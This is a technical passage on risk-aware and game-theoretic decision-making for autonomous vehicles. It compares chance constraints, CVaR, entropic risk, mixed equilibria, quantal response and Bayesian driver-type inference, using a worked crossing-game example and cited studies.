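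An engineer can make an expected-cost planner more cautious by raising the cost of a crash. Raising it from 100 points to 10,000 lowers the switching points from 2.2% and 44.4% to 0.02% and 1.6%. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping the costs this way easily turns into trial and error and can make a robot behave irrationally.

Another option is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected payoff among those that satisfy

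P(crash) ≤ *ε*.

Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, see an advantage in letting an operator or policymaker set this limit directly and decide how much performance to give up for caution. With a limit of 1%, the crossing-game planner may choose Go only up to *p* = 1% and Slow only up to *p* = 20%. At *p* = 2%, the planner gives up only 0.16 points to reduce its crash probability from 2% to 0.1%. At *p* = 30%, it has to stop and gives up 2.6 points. A limit of 5% would change nothing, because the best response never has a crash probability above 2.2%.

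A cap on crashes ignores their severity, so it permits the same actions whether the penalty for a crash is 100 points or 10,000. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this problem with value at risk, a closely related measure. At a level of 30%, value at risk is the smallest cost that has at most a 30% chance of being exceeded. In their example, one controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so it favours the second despite the 20% chance of a ten billion cost.

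Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging the costs in the worst share of cases. For the worst 30%, it is about 2.7 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second. In the crossing game, consider the worst 5% of encounters. As long as *p* is no more than 5%, every encounter in which the opponent goes falls within that share, and the average payoffs there are

Go: 10 − 110 × (*p*/0.05)

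Slow: 8 − 18 × (*p*/0.05).

These are the ordinary expected payoffs with *p* multiplied by 20. The planner acts as if the opponent were 20 times as likely to go, so its switching points fall to 0.11% and 2.2%. Majumdar and Pavone describe the general result that measures such as CVaR equal the expected loss under the worst of a set of probability distributions. This connects these measures to planners that allow for errors in *p*.

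CVaR adds less when the uncertainty is normally distributed, as the safety margin is in Wang and colleagues' planner. The average of the worst 5% of margins is then always 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so requiring that average to stay above zero has the same effect as capping the probability of a negative margin at about 2%. The two rules differ more when the distribution has an unusual tail, for example because one driver in fifty never yields.

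Entropic risk uses an exponential function to give large costs extra weight. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, write it as

*R*(*C*) = (1/*θ*) log E[exp(*θC*)],

where *C* is the cost, E is the expected value and *θ* sets the attitude to risk. A positive *θ* describes a cautious driver and a negative one a driver who seeks risk. As *θ* approaches zero, entropic risk approaches the expected cost.

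For this calculation, Slow has three possible payoffs: 8 if the opponent yields, −5 after hard braking and −105 after a crash. With *θ* = 0.01, the switching points are 1.1% and 35%. With *θ* = 0.05 they are 0.05% and 3.3%, and with *θ* = 0.1 they are 0.0004% and 0.03%. Doubling *θ* from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the planner more cautious, lowering both switching points by a factor of about a hundred. Doubling all the costs has the same effect, so an engineer who changes the unit of cost has to change *θ* as well, which the other measures here don't require.

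| Rule | Go up to | Slow up to | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 2.2% | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Crash probability at most 1% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.11% | 2.2% | 0.11% |
| Entropic risk, *θ* = 0.01 | 1.1% | 35% | 1.8% |
| Entropic risk, *θ* = 0.05 | 0.05% | 3.3% | 0.16% |

A large *θ* can also make every action look infinitely bad. In many planners, the cost grows with the square of a normally distributed error, so the expected value in the formula becomes infinite once *θ* passes a certain limit. Chandra and colleagues call this "neurotic breakdown".

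Entropic risk meets the basic requirement that an action never counts as riskier than another if its cost is no higher in every possible outcome. Adding the variance to the mean, a popular shortcut in robotics, breaks this rule. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose four equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is lower in one outcome and the same in the rest. But its costs are more spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, and a planner that minimises this sum would choose the second.

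CVaR can be inconsistent when a robot replans. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a plan exceeds its CVaR limit when the robot assesses it at the start, yet meets the limit in every situation that could arise one step later, so the robot would reject a plan it would be sure to accept at the next step. Applying the measure one step at a time, from the end of the plan back to the beginning, removes the inconsistency, but the result is harder to interpret because it is no longer the average of the worst 5% of journeys.

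### Planners that limit their risk

*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) combines a chance constraint with a game. Three cars arrive at a crossing, and each tries to cross quickly. Linear equations with Gaussian disturbances describe their motion, and each car has a quadratic cost for missing its goal and for abrupt control. Over a 10-second plan, the cars must keep their distance from one another, stay in their lanes and obey the speed limit with at least 95% probability.

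The planner divides the permitted 5% evenly among 50 time steps and the separate constraints. With only one constraint, each step would receive 0.1%. This division is cautious because a single near miss that lasts ten steps counts against the allowance ten times. The planner then converts each share into a minimum clearance. For 0.1%, the expected gap between two cars must exceed the safe distance by about 3.1 standard deviations.

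To solve the game, the algorithm assigns a penalty weight to each constraint and computes the Nash equilibrium under those weights. It then raises the weight of each constraint the cars would break, lowers the weight of each one they satisfy with a margin, and repeats. Under the paper's assumptions, this converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no car can improve its own objective without breaking a constraint.

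Ren and colleagues compared this planner with one that controlled a single car and treated the other two as obstacles that followed set paths with random deviations and, like a fixed-probability opponent, did not react. In 100 simulations, the game planner had a collision rate of 2%, and all three cars reached their goals in 4.8 seconds on average. The single-car planner had no collisions but took 9.6 seconds, because its car waited for the other two to pass. The total cost was 105.4 for the game planner and 125.4 for the single-car planner.

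Both collision rates are below the 5% limit, but 100 simulations are too few to confirm that the game planner meets it. Two collisions in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The game planner also had a large advantage. It was given every car's costs and controlled all three cars, so the other cars followed the equilibrium. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the model is wrong. They also ran 50 trials with small robots and had no collisions, but one program controlled every robot in those trials too.

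In the crossing game, the planner can always meet a cap on crash probability by choosing Stop, which has no risk, but a moving car may have no risk-free action. Xu and colleagues tested a planner with a 1% limit at each time step, so the expected gap to the other car had to exceed the safe distance by 2.33 standard deviations. The uncertainty grew along the forecast until the required clearance was wider than the lane. In 14.2% of planning cycles, the planner found no permitted plan and the car repeated its last control command. Of 100 trials, ten ended in a collision, and in another 32 the car never reached its exit.

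A planner that ignored uncertainty collided more often, 36 times. It assumed that the other car would continue straight, and in 35 of the collisions that car turned left. Xu and colleagues' own method calculates the collision probability before it plans. If the probability exceeds 1%, the method keeps the ego vehicle in the part of its lane before the other car's path, so there is always a permitted plan. It had no collisions in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Its successful crossings took 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds for the planner that ignored uncertainty.

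An earlier approach, from Bernhard's (2022) Munich doctoral thesis *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, limits how long a car drives too close to others. It starts from the observation that people often drive closer than the formal safe distance in dense traffic, and do so between 4% and 8% of the time during lane changes. The thesis gives the planner a similar allowance, *β*, the largest expected share of time that the car may spend inside the safe distance. A separate limit keeps the expected risk of a collision close to zero.

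The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and looks further ahead along the promising ones. To predict how another driver will behave, it divides the following gaps that the driver might prefer, from 0 to 4 seconds, into 16 intervals. Each interval is a hypothesis about the driver, and the planner weights the hypotheses by how well they fit the driver's past behaviour. During the search, it concentrates on the reactions that would be worst for the ego vehicle.

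Sometimes no single action makes good use of the allowance, so the ego vehicle also chooses at random. Suppose merging at once would put the car inside the safe distance 30% of the time, waiting would avoid this entirely, and *β* is 10%. The planner can merge with probability one third and wait otherwise, which puts the car inside the safe distance 10% of the time on average.

Bernhard tested the planner on motorway entries and left turns, with 200 simulated scenarios for each setting. The simulated drivers varied in five traits, which changed slightly at every step, while the planner modelled only one of them. There were no collisions with *β* at 10%, but some occurred once *β* reached 20%, because the car then relied more on its imperfect predictions and less on its distance from other cars. A version that knew the drivers' true behaviour had no collisions on motorway entries at any setting,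 but it still had some in left turns. Raising *β* also shortened the expected wait.

In the motorway entries, the car spent about as much time closer than the safe distance as *β* allowed, up to a setting of 20%. Above that, the extra allowance no longer helped it merge, and it left it unused. When Bernhard instead gave simpler planners a penalty for each violation, scaled according to *β*, their behaviour had no clear relation to the setting. A penalty discourages every violation, whereas a limit lets the planner use its whole allowance if that helps it make progress.

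One planner in the thesis resembles one that assumes an opponent acts with fixed probabilities. It drew other drivers' behaviour at random from the full range and never updated its beliefs, although its simulated drivers still reacted to the cars ahead of them. It was too passive when entering motorways. It completed more left turns than the planners it was compared with, but it often crashed in them when it had only one second to plan.

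All these limits are very loose by the standards of real traffic. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, calculate that a 0.1% risk in every 10-second plan would mean a safety violation about every three hours. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk would mean one about every 17 minutes, and a 5% risk one about every three minutes. These are upper bounds on how often violations would occur, because a car on an empty road would run far less risk than its limit allows. Even so, the comparable risk for human drivers is below one in ten million.

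A stricter limit requires reliable estimates of very rare behaviour. Cheng and colleagues fitted common statistical models to recordings of German motorway traffic, and made the task easier by giving the models each driver's target lane. Normal distributions were reasonably accurate for events with a probability of 1% or more, but were often wrong by several orders of magnitude for rarer events. Combining up to four normal distributions did not help. In the crossing game, a cap of one crash in ten million encounters would permit Slow only if the opponent went less than twice in a million encounters. To establish that with 95% confidence, an observer would have to watch about 1.5 million drivers and see all of them yield.

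## Probabilities derived from the other driver's incentives

Few designers can watch enough drivers to measure how often rare behaviour occurs, but they can use game theory to derive the probabilities of the other driver's actions from what that driver stands to gain or lose. In a mixed equilibrium, both drivers reason perfectly and choose their actions at random. In noisy-choice models, a driver usually does what is best for them but sometimes errs. Both approaches require the modeller to guess the payoffs instead of the probabilities.

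### The mixed equilibrium of the crossing game

Besides the two equilibria in which exactly one car goes, the two-action crossing game has one in which both cars choose at random. In this equilibrium, the opponent goes with a probability *p* that makes the ego vehicle indifferent between its two actions. Stopping is worth 0, so going must also be worth 0:

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 0, which gives *p* = 10/110 = 1/11.

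Both cars have the same payoffs, so the ego vehicle also goes with probability 1/11. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, because every strategy has an average payoff of 0 against an opponent that goes one time in eleven.

The cars crash in 1 of 121 encounters (0.8%), both wait in 100 of 121 (83%), and exactly one goes in the other 20 (17%). Each car averages 0 points, no more than it would get by always waiting. If the cars choose again after every standoff, with the same probabilities, at least one goes after about six rounds on average, and the encounter ends in a crash one time in 21. The crashes happen because the two cars choose independently. A traffic signal prevents them by linking the two choices, so that one car gets a green light only while the other has a red one.

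The equation for *p* contains only the ego vehicle's payoffs. If the ego vehicle would lose 1,000 points in a crash instead of 100, *p* falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%. The opponent goes less often although its own payoffs have not changed, while the ego vehicle still goes one time in eleven despite its larger potential loss. If the ego vehicle's loss stays at 100 points but the opponent is a heavy lorry that would lose only 10, the lorry still goes one time in eleven, but the ego vehicle has to go half the time to keep the lorry driver indifferent. Few people would expect a small car to go more often when it meets a lorry than when it meets another small car.

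An individual driver also has no incentive to choose 1/11, since an indifferent driver does equally well with any other probability. The equilibrium makes more sense as a description of a population. Suppose all drivers come from one pool and tend to repeat what has worked for them. If fewer than one in eleven go, going works better than waiting, so more drivers start to do it. Above that share, crashes make going worse than waiting, and fewer drivers keep doing it. The share of drivers who go therefore settles near 1/11.

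This argument fails if the drivers can tell their positions apart. If those arriving from the right go slightly more often than 1/11, those arriving from the left do better to wait. That makes going safer for the drivers on the right, so more of them go, until one side always goes and the other always waits, which is a priority rule of the kind most crossings already have.

The result also depends on which actions the modeller includes. If the ego vehicle can also choose Slow, that action is worth 6.4 points when *p* is 1/11, so the ego vehicle no longer has any reason to mix Go and Stop. It would be willing to mix Slow with Go only if the opponent went 2.2% of the time, and Slow with Stop only if the opponent went 44.4% of the time. The probability changes so much with the list of actions that it is a poor forecast of a real driver's behaviour.

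### Simulated road users who mix

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a zebra crossing as a game and simulated a mixed equilibrium a million times. A cyclist can yield, dismount and walk across, or ride across, and an approaching vehicle can go or stop. Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs themselves. At medium speed, for example, the cyclist gets 20 for riding across in front of a vehicle that stops and −500 for being hit while riding.

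When the vehicle has a human driver, the cyclist rides with probability 14/221 (6.3%) and otherwise yields, and the driver goes with probability 7/261 (2.7%). The two therefore collide in 0.17% of encounters and reach a standoff in 91%. An automated vehicle's payoffs make stopping its best action whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides and is never hit. Collisions therefore fell as the share of automated vehicles rose, but this result depends on the assumptions that these vehicles always stop and that cyclists can recognise them.

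The simulation also produced more collisions at low speeds, which Michieli and Badia attribute to people crossing more readily when the risk to them is smaller. In a mixed equilibrium, however, the cyclist's probability of going depends only on the driver's payoffs, so a milder injury to the cyclist makes only the driver more likely to go. With the paper's payoffs, halving the cyclist's loss to 250 would raise the driver's probability from 2.7% to 5.1% and leave the cyclist's at 6.3%.

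*Quantum game models for interaction-aware decision-making in automated driving* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2025) reports that mixed strategies performed badly in simulated driving. An ego vehicle that drew its action from the mixed equilibrium collided in 48% of merges, compared with 3.1% for a vehicle using a standard lane-changing rule. At roundabout entries, the mixed-equilibrium vehicle collided in 28.6% of cases, compared with 7.9% for a vehicle using a standard car-following rule.

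In the merging game, each car gets 0 for a crash and 1 if both hold back. Each car goes with probability 9/13 (69%) in equilibrium, largely because a crash is only one point worse than a standoff. In the roundabout game, the probability is 60%. If a crash were worth −100 points in the same tables, the probabilities would be about 8% and 5%, and two cars using them would crash in fewer than 1% of encounters. According to the paper, the other car chose each of its actions half the time. With a crash worth 0, merging is the best response to such a car, even though it ends in a crash half the time.

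The reported 48% collision rate for merging also does not fit the experiment as described. An ego vehicle that goes 69% of the time should collide with a 50/50 opponent in about 35% of merges. A rate of 48% would be expected if both cars drew from the mixed equilibrium.

The paper proposes an alternative that derives its probabilities from the mathematics of quantum mechanics and runs on an ordinary computer. Its best version collided in 2.8% of merges and 1.3% of roundabout entries. The model can link the two cars' choices, much as a traffic signal does, but a planner cannot impose such a link on a human driver. *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2026) presents a later version of the method that uses probabilities only when two other steps fail. The planner first looks for an action that is best whatever the others do, and then for a single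 equilibrium in pure strategies. If it finds neither, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff instead of drawing one at random.

### Mixing over whole trajectories

A mixed strategy can also be a probability distribution over whole trajectories. At equilibrium, each player's distribution still minimises that player's expected cost, given the others' distributions.

Some games between moving vehicles have no equilibrium without randomisation. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple version of tag. A pursuer and an evader each pick a point between −1 and 1. The pursuer tries to minimise the squared distance between them, and the evader tries to maximise it. Whichever point the evader picks, the pursuer does best to pick the same one, but the evader then does better elsewhere. With randomisation,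 there is an equilibrium in which the evader picks −1 or 1 with equal probability and the pursuer picks 0.

Engineers often add a penalty, such as one for hard acceleration, so that an equilibrium in pure strategies exists. Peters and colleagues show that the players can then compute different equilibria. With one such penalty, their game has a local equilibrium in which both players stand at −1 and another in which both stand at 1. If each player computes a different one, they end up at opposite ends, much like two drivers who disagree about whose turn it is.

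Their method instead gives each player a small set of candidate trajectories and a probability for each. A neural network proposes the candidates from the players' positions, and an optimiser turns each proposal into a trajectory that the vehicle can follow. The two players' networks train against each other beforehand. In the game of tag, the trained system produces a mixed strategy within 2 milliseconds.

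In a game of tag, being unpredictable helps because the players' interests are directly opposed. Two drivers at a crossing both lose if they surprise each other, so in traffic a distribution over trajectories is more useful for representing uncertainty about the other driver than for modelling deliberate randomisation.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, use it in this way. Their model starts with a nominal strategy for each agent, the distribution of trajectories it would follow if nobody else were there. Each agent then balances the expected cost of conflicts against the cost of departing from its nominal strategy:

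*pᵢ** = arg min over *pᵢ* of Σⱼ E[*l*] + *D*(*pᵢ* ‖ *qᵢ*),

where *l* is the cost of a conflict between two trajectories, *qᵢ* is the nominal strategy and *D* measures how far *pᵢ* differs from it.

The algorithm samples trajectories from each nominal strategy and gives them equal weights. For each agent in turn, it multiplies each trajectory's weight by exp(−expected conflict cost) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then repeats the process. Suppose two cars can each cross first or wait, and a conflict has a cost of 2 if both try to cross first. The second car starts with equal weights on the two options, so crossing first has an expected cost of 1 for the first car, whose weight on it drops from 50% to 27%. The second car now faces an opponent that is less likely to cross first, so its own weight on crossing first drops only to 37%.

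Sun and colleagues learn both the nominal strategies and the conflict cost from recorded trajectories. Inferring objectives from behaviour is called an inverse game. Training took under 20 minutes with fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulations where a robot and four other agents had to pass through the same point, the robot acted about as well as one that knew the true game. Because the recordings came from simulated agents, these results do not show that human drivers follow such an equilibrium.

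*Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for left turns at crossings without signals. The planner keeps a library of payoff settings learned from recorded drivers, loads the one that best matches the oncoming driver's behaviour, and then solves a mixed-strategy game. The paper reports better-timed and more accurate decisions on recorded traffic and in trials with people at the controls.

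### The noisy-choice rule

In a noisy-choice model, every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher one:

P(*b*) ∝ exp(*β* × *r*(*b*)),

where *r*(*b*) is the opponent's payoff from action *b* and *β* measures how reliably the driver picks the best action. With *β* = 0, the driver chooses all actions with equal probability. As *β* grows, the driver's behaviour approaches a best response. Roboticists call this rule noisy rationality or a Boltzmann policy.

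The opponent's payoffs depend on what the ego vehicle does, so its probabilities do too. In the two-action crossing game, an opponent that can see the ego vehicle's move goes with these probabilities:

| *β* | If the ego vehicle stops | If the ego vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 99% | Practically 0% |

With *β* = 0.05, Go is worth 10 − 110 × 0.0067 ≈ 9.3 points to the ego vehicle. Slow is never worth more than 8, so the planner chooses Go. With *β* = 0.01, Go is worth about −20, and the planner does not choose it. The planner's choice therefore depends heavily on *β*, which has meaning only relative to the unit of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling *β*. Some planners also treat *β* as a measure of confidence in the model and adjust it during an encounter.

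The noisy-choice rule, unlike a mixed equilibrium, derives the other driver's probabilities from that driver's own incentives. When the ego vehicle goes, a lorry driver who would lose 10 points in a crash also goes 38% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a driver who would lose 100. This matches the expectation that drivers with less to lose are pushier.

The rule also implies that drivers make mistakes less often when the consequences for them are worse. That is reasonable for a driver who has seen the ego vehicle and slightly misjudges the situation, but not for one who is looking at a phone and does not know that a crash is possible. Suppose that a distracted driver goes 20% of the time whatever the ego vehicle does. The planner with *β* = 0.05 still chooses Go, crashes in 20% of such encounters and averages −12 points. A planner that assumed a fixed 20% chance of the other driver going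 would choose Slow, crash in 1% and average 4.4 points.

### Quantal response equilibrium

If both drivers move at the same moment, neither can respond to a move it has already seen. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player makes a noisy choice based on the other's probabilities, and those probabilities are themselves the result of a noisy choice. If both cars in the crossing game go with the same probability *p*, it has to satisfy

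*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(10 − 110*p*))).

With *β* = 0.05, *p* is about 27%, and the cars crash in about 7% of encounters. As *β* grows, *p* approaches 1/11, its value in the mixed equilibrium.

With the same payoffs and the same *β*, the other driver goes 27% of the time when the cars choose simultaneously and 0.7% of the time after seeing the ego vehicle go. In this game, the assumption about who sees whose move matters more than the exact amount of noise.

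Noise does not necessarily determine which car goes first either. With *β* = 0.05, the game has two further equilibria, in which one car goes about 48% of the time and the other about 10%. With *β* = 0.04, the only remaining equilibrium is the one where each car goes 29% of the time.

### Counting on influence

In leader-follower planning, the planner acts as the leader and chooses its move first, expecting the opponent to see the move and react. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

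*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) combines leader-follower planning with noisy choice. Its strategic planner plans several seconds ahead using a simplified model of how the cars move. Starting from the last time step, it considers every situation and every action the ego vehicle could take. For each pair, it calculates how much each possible response is worth to the human driver, converts these values into probabilities with the noisy-choice rule, and uses the probabilities to average the ego vehicle's payoff. It then selects the action with the highest average payoff in each situation, uses that payoff as the situation's value, and repeats the calculation one step earlier.

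A tactical planner then computes the trajectory for less than a second ahead, using a more accurate model of the car. It adds the strategic planner's value for the situation at the end of that trajectory. Because the strategic calculation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, Fisac and colleagues limit it to pairs and compute it in advance.

The argument for counting on the ego vehicle's influence over other drivers is that a car that ignores it can get stuck. In the crossing game, this can happen even to a planner that learns from experience. If drivers follow the noisy-choice rule with *β* = 0.05 and the ego vehicle begins by stopping at every crossing, it observes 62% of opponents go. If it treats this as a fixed probability, Stop is its best response, because Slow is worthwhile only below 44.4%. It therefore keeps stopping, and the new data makes it more confident in its mistake,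 because it never gets the data that would show that almost all opponents yield when it goes.

Fisac and colleagues argue, however, that counting on influence over other drivers can make a car drive too aggressively. They report this problem with earlier planners that chose a whole trajectory and assumed that the human driver would adapt to it. Such a planner treats the human as a pure follower, who takes the ego vehicle's plan as settled and never tries to influence it in return. The human would also have to see or predict that plan exactly, which is realistic only over very short periods.

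In their own model, the human reacts only to the ego vehicle's current action, and the planner recalculates as the encounter develops. They add that the behaviour depends on the objective, which can include a penalty for making other drivers manoeuvre abruptly. But in their overtaking example, the planner still puts pressure on the other driver. The ego vehicle comes up behind a slower car, and the planner assigns a high value to the space directly behind that car because being there may induce its driver to move over. If the driver stays put, the ego vehicle changes lanes and overtakes. On a real road, this approach could easily amount to tailgating.

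Both sides are right about a different group of drivers. Ignoring influence is a mistake with drivers who are paying attention, and relying on it is a mistake with those who are not. A planner can allow for both. Suppose that a share *d* of drivers are distracted and go 20% of the time regardless, while the others follow the noisy-choice rule with *β* = 0.05 and, for simplicity, always yield to a car that rolls in slowly. The expected payoffs are then roughly

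*U*(Go) = 9.3 − 21.3*d*

*U*(Slow) = 8 − 3.6*d*.

Slow becomes the better choice once more than about 7% of drivers are distracted. The planner still uses its influence over attentive drivers, since Slow also relies on them to yield, but it no longer risks a full-speed crash if a driver fails to yield. Both *d* and the 20% have to be estimated by observing drivers, because they can't be derived from incentives.

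### What human data show

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether drivers anticipate one another. It uses video recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In its model, each driver tries to keep to a preferred speed and lane, drive smoothly and avoid other vehicles. Up to ten parameters describe how much the driver cares about each goal and how late the driver notices what others do.

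They compared three versions with the same kinds of cost. In the game version, the vehicles' plans form a Nash equilibrium, so each driver pursues its own goals and anticipates the others. In the independent version, each vehicle reacts to a fixed forecast of the others and assumes that they will not react to it. In the cooperative version, all the vehicles minimise their total cost together. Khakpour and colleagues fitted each version separately, then predicted vehicles left out of the fitting, using only their starting states and routes. The average position errors, in metres, were as follows:

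| Version | Vehicles with another nearby | Vehicles with none nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 8.04 | 7.31 |

The game's advantage over the independent version is 0.47 m when there is another vehicle to interact with and only 0.07 m when there is not. This is good evidence that mutual anticipation accounts for the difference, because a model that was better at predicting driving in general would have been better in both groups. The difference is small, about 6% of the error. Most of the error is in timing, partly because the recordings do not include the traffic signals' phases. In a separate test on 96 vehicles, in which the models also received each vehicle's end point, the differences in position error were not significant.

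Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium as a computing device and do not claim that drivers solve games. Their data also provide little evidence about the encounters at the centre of the dispute. Of the 819 vehicles, 703 were at intersections with signals, and crossing vehicles usually stayed far apart. The term for avoiding an imminent conflict acts mainly within about 3 m, but the median predicted separation was 9 to 13 m, so the recordings were not enough to determine how much weight drivers give to avoiding such a conflict.

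In 93 simulated conflicts with nearly simultaneous arrivals, raising that weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced collisions from 43% to 12%. Adding a much stiffer penalty for near-contact and a higher steering weight reduced them to zero. The evidence therefore supports anticipation in ordinary traffic but does not show how drivers respond when a car pushes into a narrow gap.

The fitted delays suggest another limit on influence. Drivers with another vehicle nearby appeared to notice its movements after a median of 1.3 seconds, though the recordings only partly determine this figure. At 10 m/s, a car covers 13 m in that time. A planner that edges forward to test whether the other driver will yield therefore needs enough room to wait for a reaction.

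Quantal response has had a narrower test. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* fits it to drone recordings from two intersections in Florida, using 819 moments when a left-turning car and an oncoming car were in conflict. In the model, the equivalent of *β* varies with the distance to the point where the paths cross. For oncoming drivers, the fitted value rose as they got closer, so their choices became more consistent with their payoffs. For turning drivers, it peaked 12 m from that point.

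The model's most likely action matched 78.8% of the turning drivers' choices among three accelerations, and 78.5% of the oncoming drivers' choices among five. The reported version of the model is the one that scored best on the test data, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The results show that quantal response can describe such turns fairly well, but the paper gives no comparable figure for a Nash equilibrium, so we can't tell whether it describes them better than perfect rationality would.

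The paper compares quantal response with a Nash equilibrium in 1,000 simulated encounters in which the same model controlled both cars. There were 19 collisions with the fitted quantal response model, 15 with an unfitted version and 23 with a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. These differences are too small to rank the models. The fitted model took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.2 for the Nash equilibrium. In one case where the cars arrived almost together, the turning car crept forward while letting the other pass, as human drivers often do. This makes the model's behaviour plausible, but a simulation with two copies of the same model cannot test how it would cope with a human driver who behaves differently.

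People may also depart from their incentives in a consistent direction, which random noise cannot represent. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people in an online survey to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fee for returning the car late. The light had a 95% chance of turning red in some questions and a 5% chance in others. Most respondents stopped in both cases, although accelerating was the better choice on average when the chance was 5%.

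With two options, the noisy-choice rule can never give the worse one a probability above 50%, whatever the value of *β*. It therefore cannot explain why most people stopped when the risk was 5%. Kwon and colleagues compared it with a model based on cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky decisions from behavioural economics. This risk-aware model first changes the rewards and probabilities to reflect how people perceive them, and then applies the noisy-choice rule. In particular, it can give small probabilities extra weight:

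*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*), with *γ* between 0 and 1.

If an opponent in the crossing game believes that the ego vehicle will go 5% of the time, going is worth 4.5 points to them on average, and the noisy-choice rule with *β* = 0.05 predicts that they go 56% of the time. With *γ* = 0.6 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the driver treats the 5% risk as about 15%. Going then seems to be worth −6 points, and the predicted probability of going falls to 42%. A planner that ignored this weighting would expect the driver to be bolder than they are and might wait unnecessarily.

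The risk-aware model described the survey answers better overall, but its advantage came from the questions with a 5% risk. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did equally well. When one option was clearly better, respondents chose it 93% of the time. The risk-aware model was also a better fit for simulated drivers who accelerated when they should have stopped, so its advantage is not limited to describing overly cautious behaviour.

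The model has more parameters than the noisy-choice rule, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. The survey also involved no driving. Respondents had either eight seconds or unlimited time to answer, and the risk came from a traffic light that did not react to them. Kwon and colleagues did test whether the better predictions improved a robot's plans, but only with a robot arm that stacked cups alongside ten people. When the arm used the risk-aware model, it got in people's way less and they finished sooner.

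## Learning which kind of driver one faces

In the mixed population described earlier, 10% of drivers are pushy and always go, and 90% are courteous and always yield. The planner cannot see a driver's type, but the type affects how the car approaches the crossing, so watching the car for a second helps the planner predict what the driver will do. If drivers instead chose at random each time, watching would delay the planner without improving its prediction.

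### Updating a belief about the driver

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should change a belief. If *b* is the planner's belief that the opponent is pushy and *o* is what it observes, the new belief is

*b*′ = *b* · P(*o* | pushy) / [*b* · P(*o* | pushy) + (1 − *b*) · P(*o* | courteous)].

Suppose the other car has not braked after one second. This happens with probability 0.95 if the driver is pushy and 0.3 if the driver is courteous, since some courteous drivers brake late. The belief that the driver is pushy rises from 10% to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27) ≈ 26%. If the car has still not braked after another second, the belief rises to 53%.

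Braking is stronger evidence. A courteous driver brakes in the first second with probability 0.7 and a pushy one with probability 0.05, so if the driver brakes in that second, the estimated probability that they are pushy falls from 10% to 0.8%.

The 53% figure assumes that, for a driver of a given type, behaviour in the first second is independent of behaviour in the next. But a courteous driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle will probably fail to brake in both. If the second observation adds no information, the belief that the driver is pushy should stay at 26%, and a planner that treats the observations as independent becomes too confident in it.

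The evidence also depends on what the ego vehicle does. If it stands well back from the line, even a courteous driver has little reason to brake. Suppose courteous drivers then fail to brake 90% of the time. The estimated probability that the driver is pushy rises only to 10.5% if the other car does not brake and falls only to 5.3% if it does. Slow is the best response at both values, so the observation does not change the planner's choice. Creeping forward gives the other driver a reason to react, which makes the reaction more informative.

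### The value of one observation

If the ego vehicle acts at once, its best action is Slow, with an expected payoff of 6.2 and a crash probability of 0.5%. If it can watch the other car for a second first, 1,000 encounters divide as follows:

| Observation | Pushy drivers | Courteous drivers | Belief in "pushy" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes | 5 | 630 | 0.8% | Go |
| The car does not brake | 95 | 270 | 26% | Slow |

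The expected payoff, before any cost of delay, is

(630 × 10 − 5 × 100 + 270 × 8 − 95 × 10) / 1,000 = 7.01.

The observation is therefore worth 0.81 points, and the ego vehicle should look first if a second's delay loses fewer points than that. A perfect observation would be worth 2.8 points, because the ego vehicle could go for courteous drivers and stop for pushy ones, averaging 9 points.

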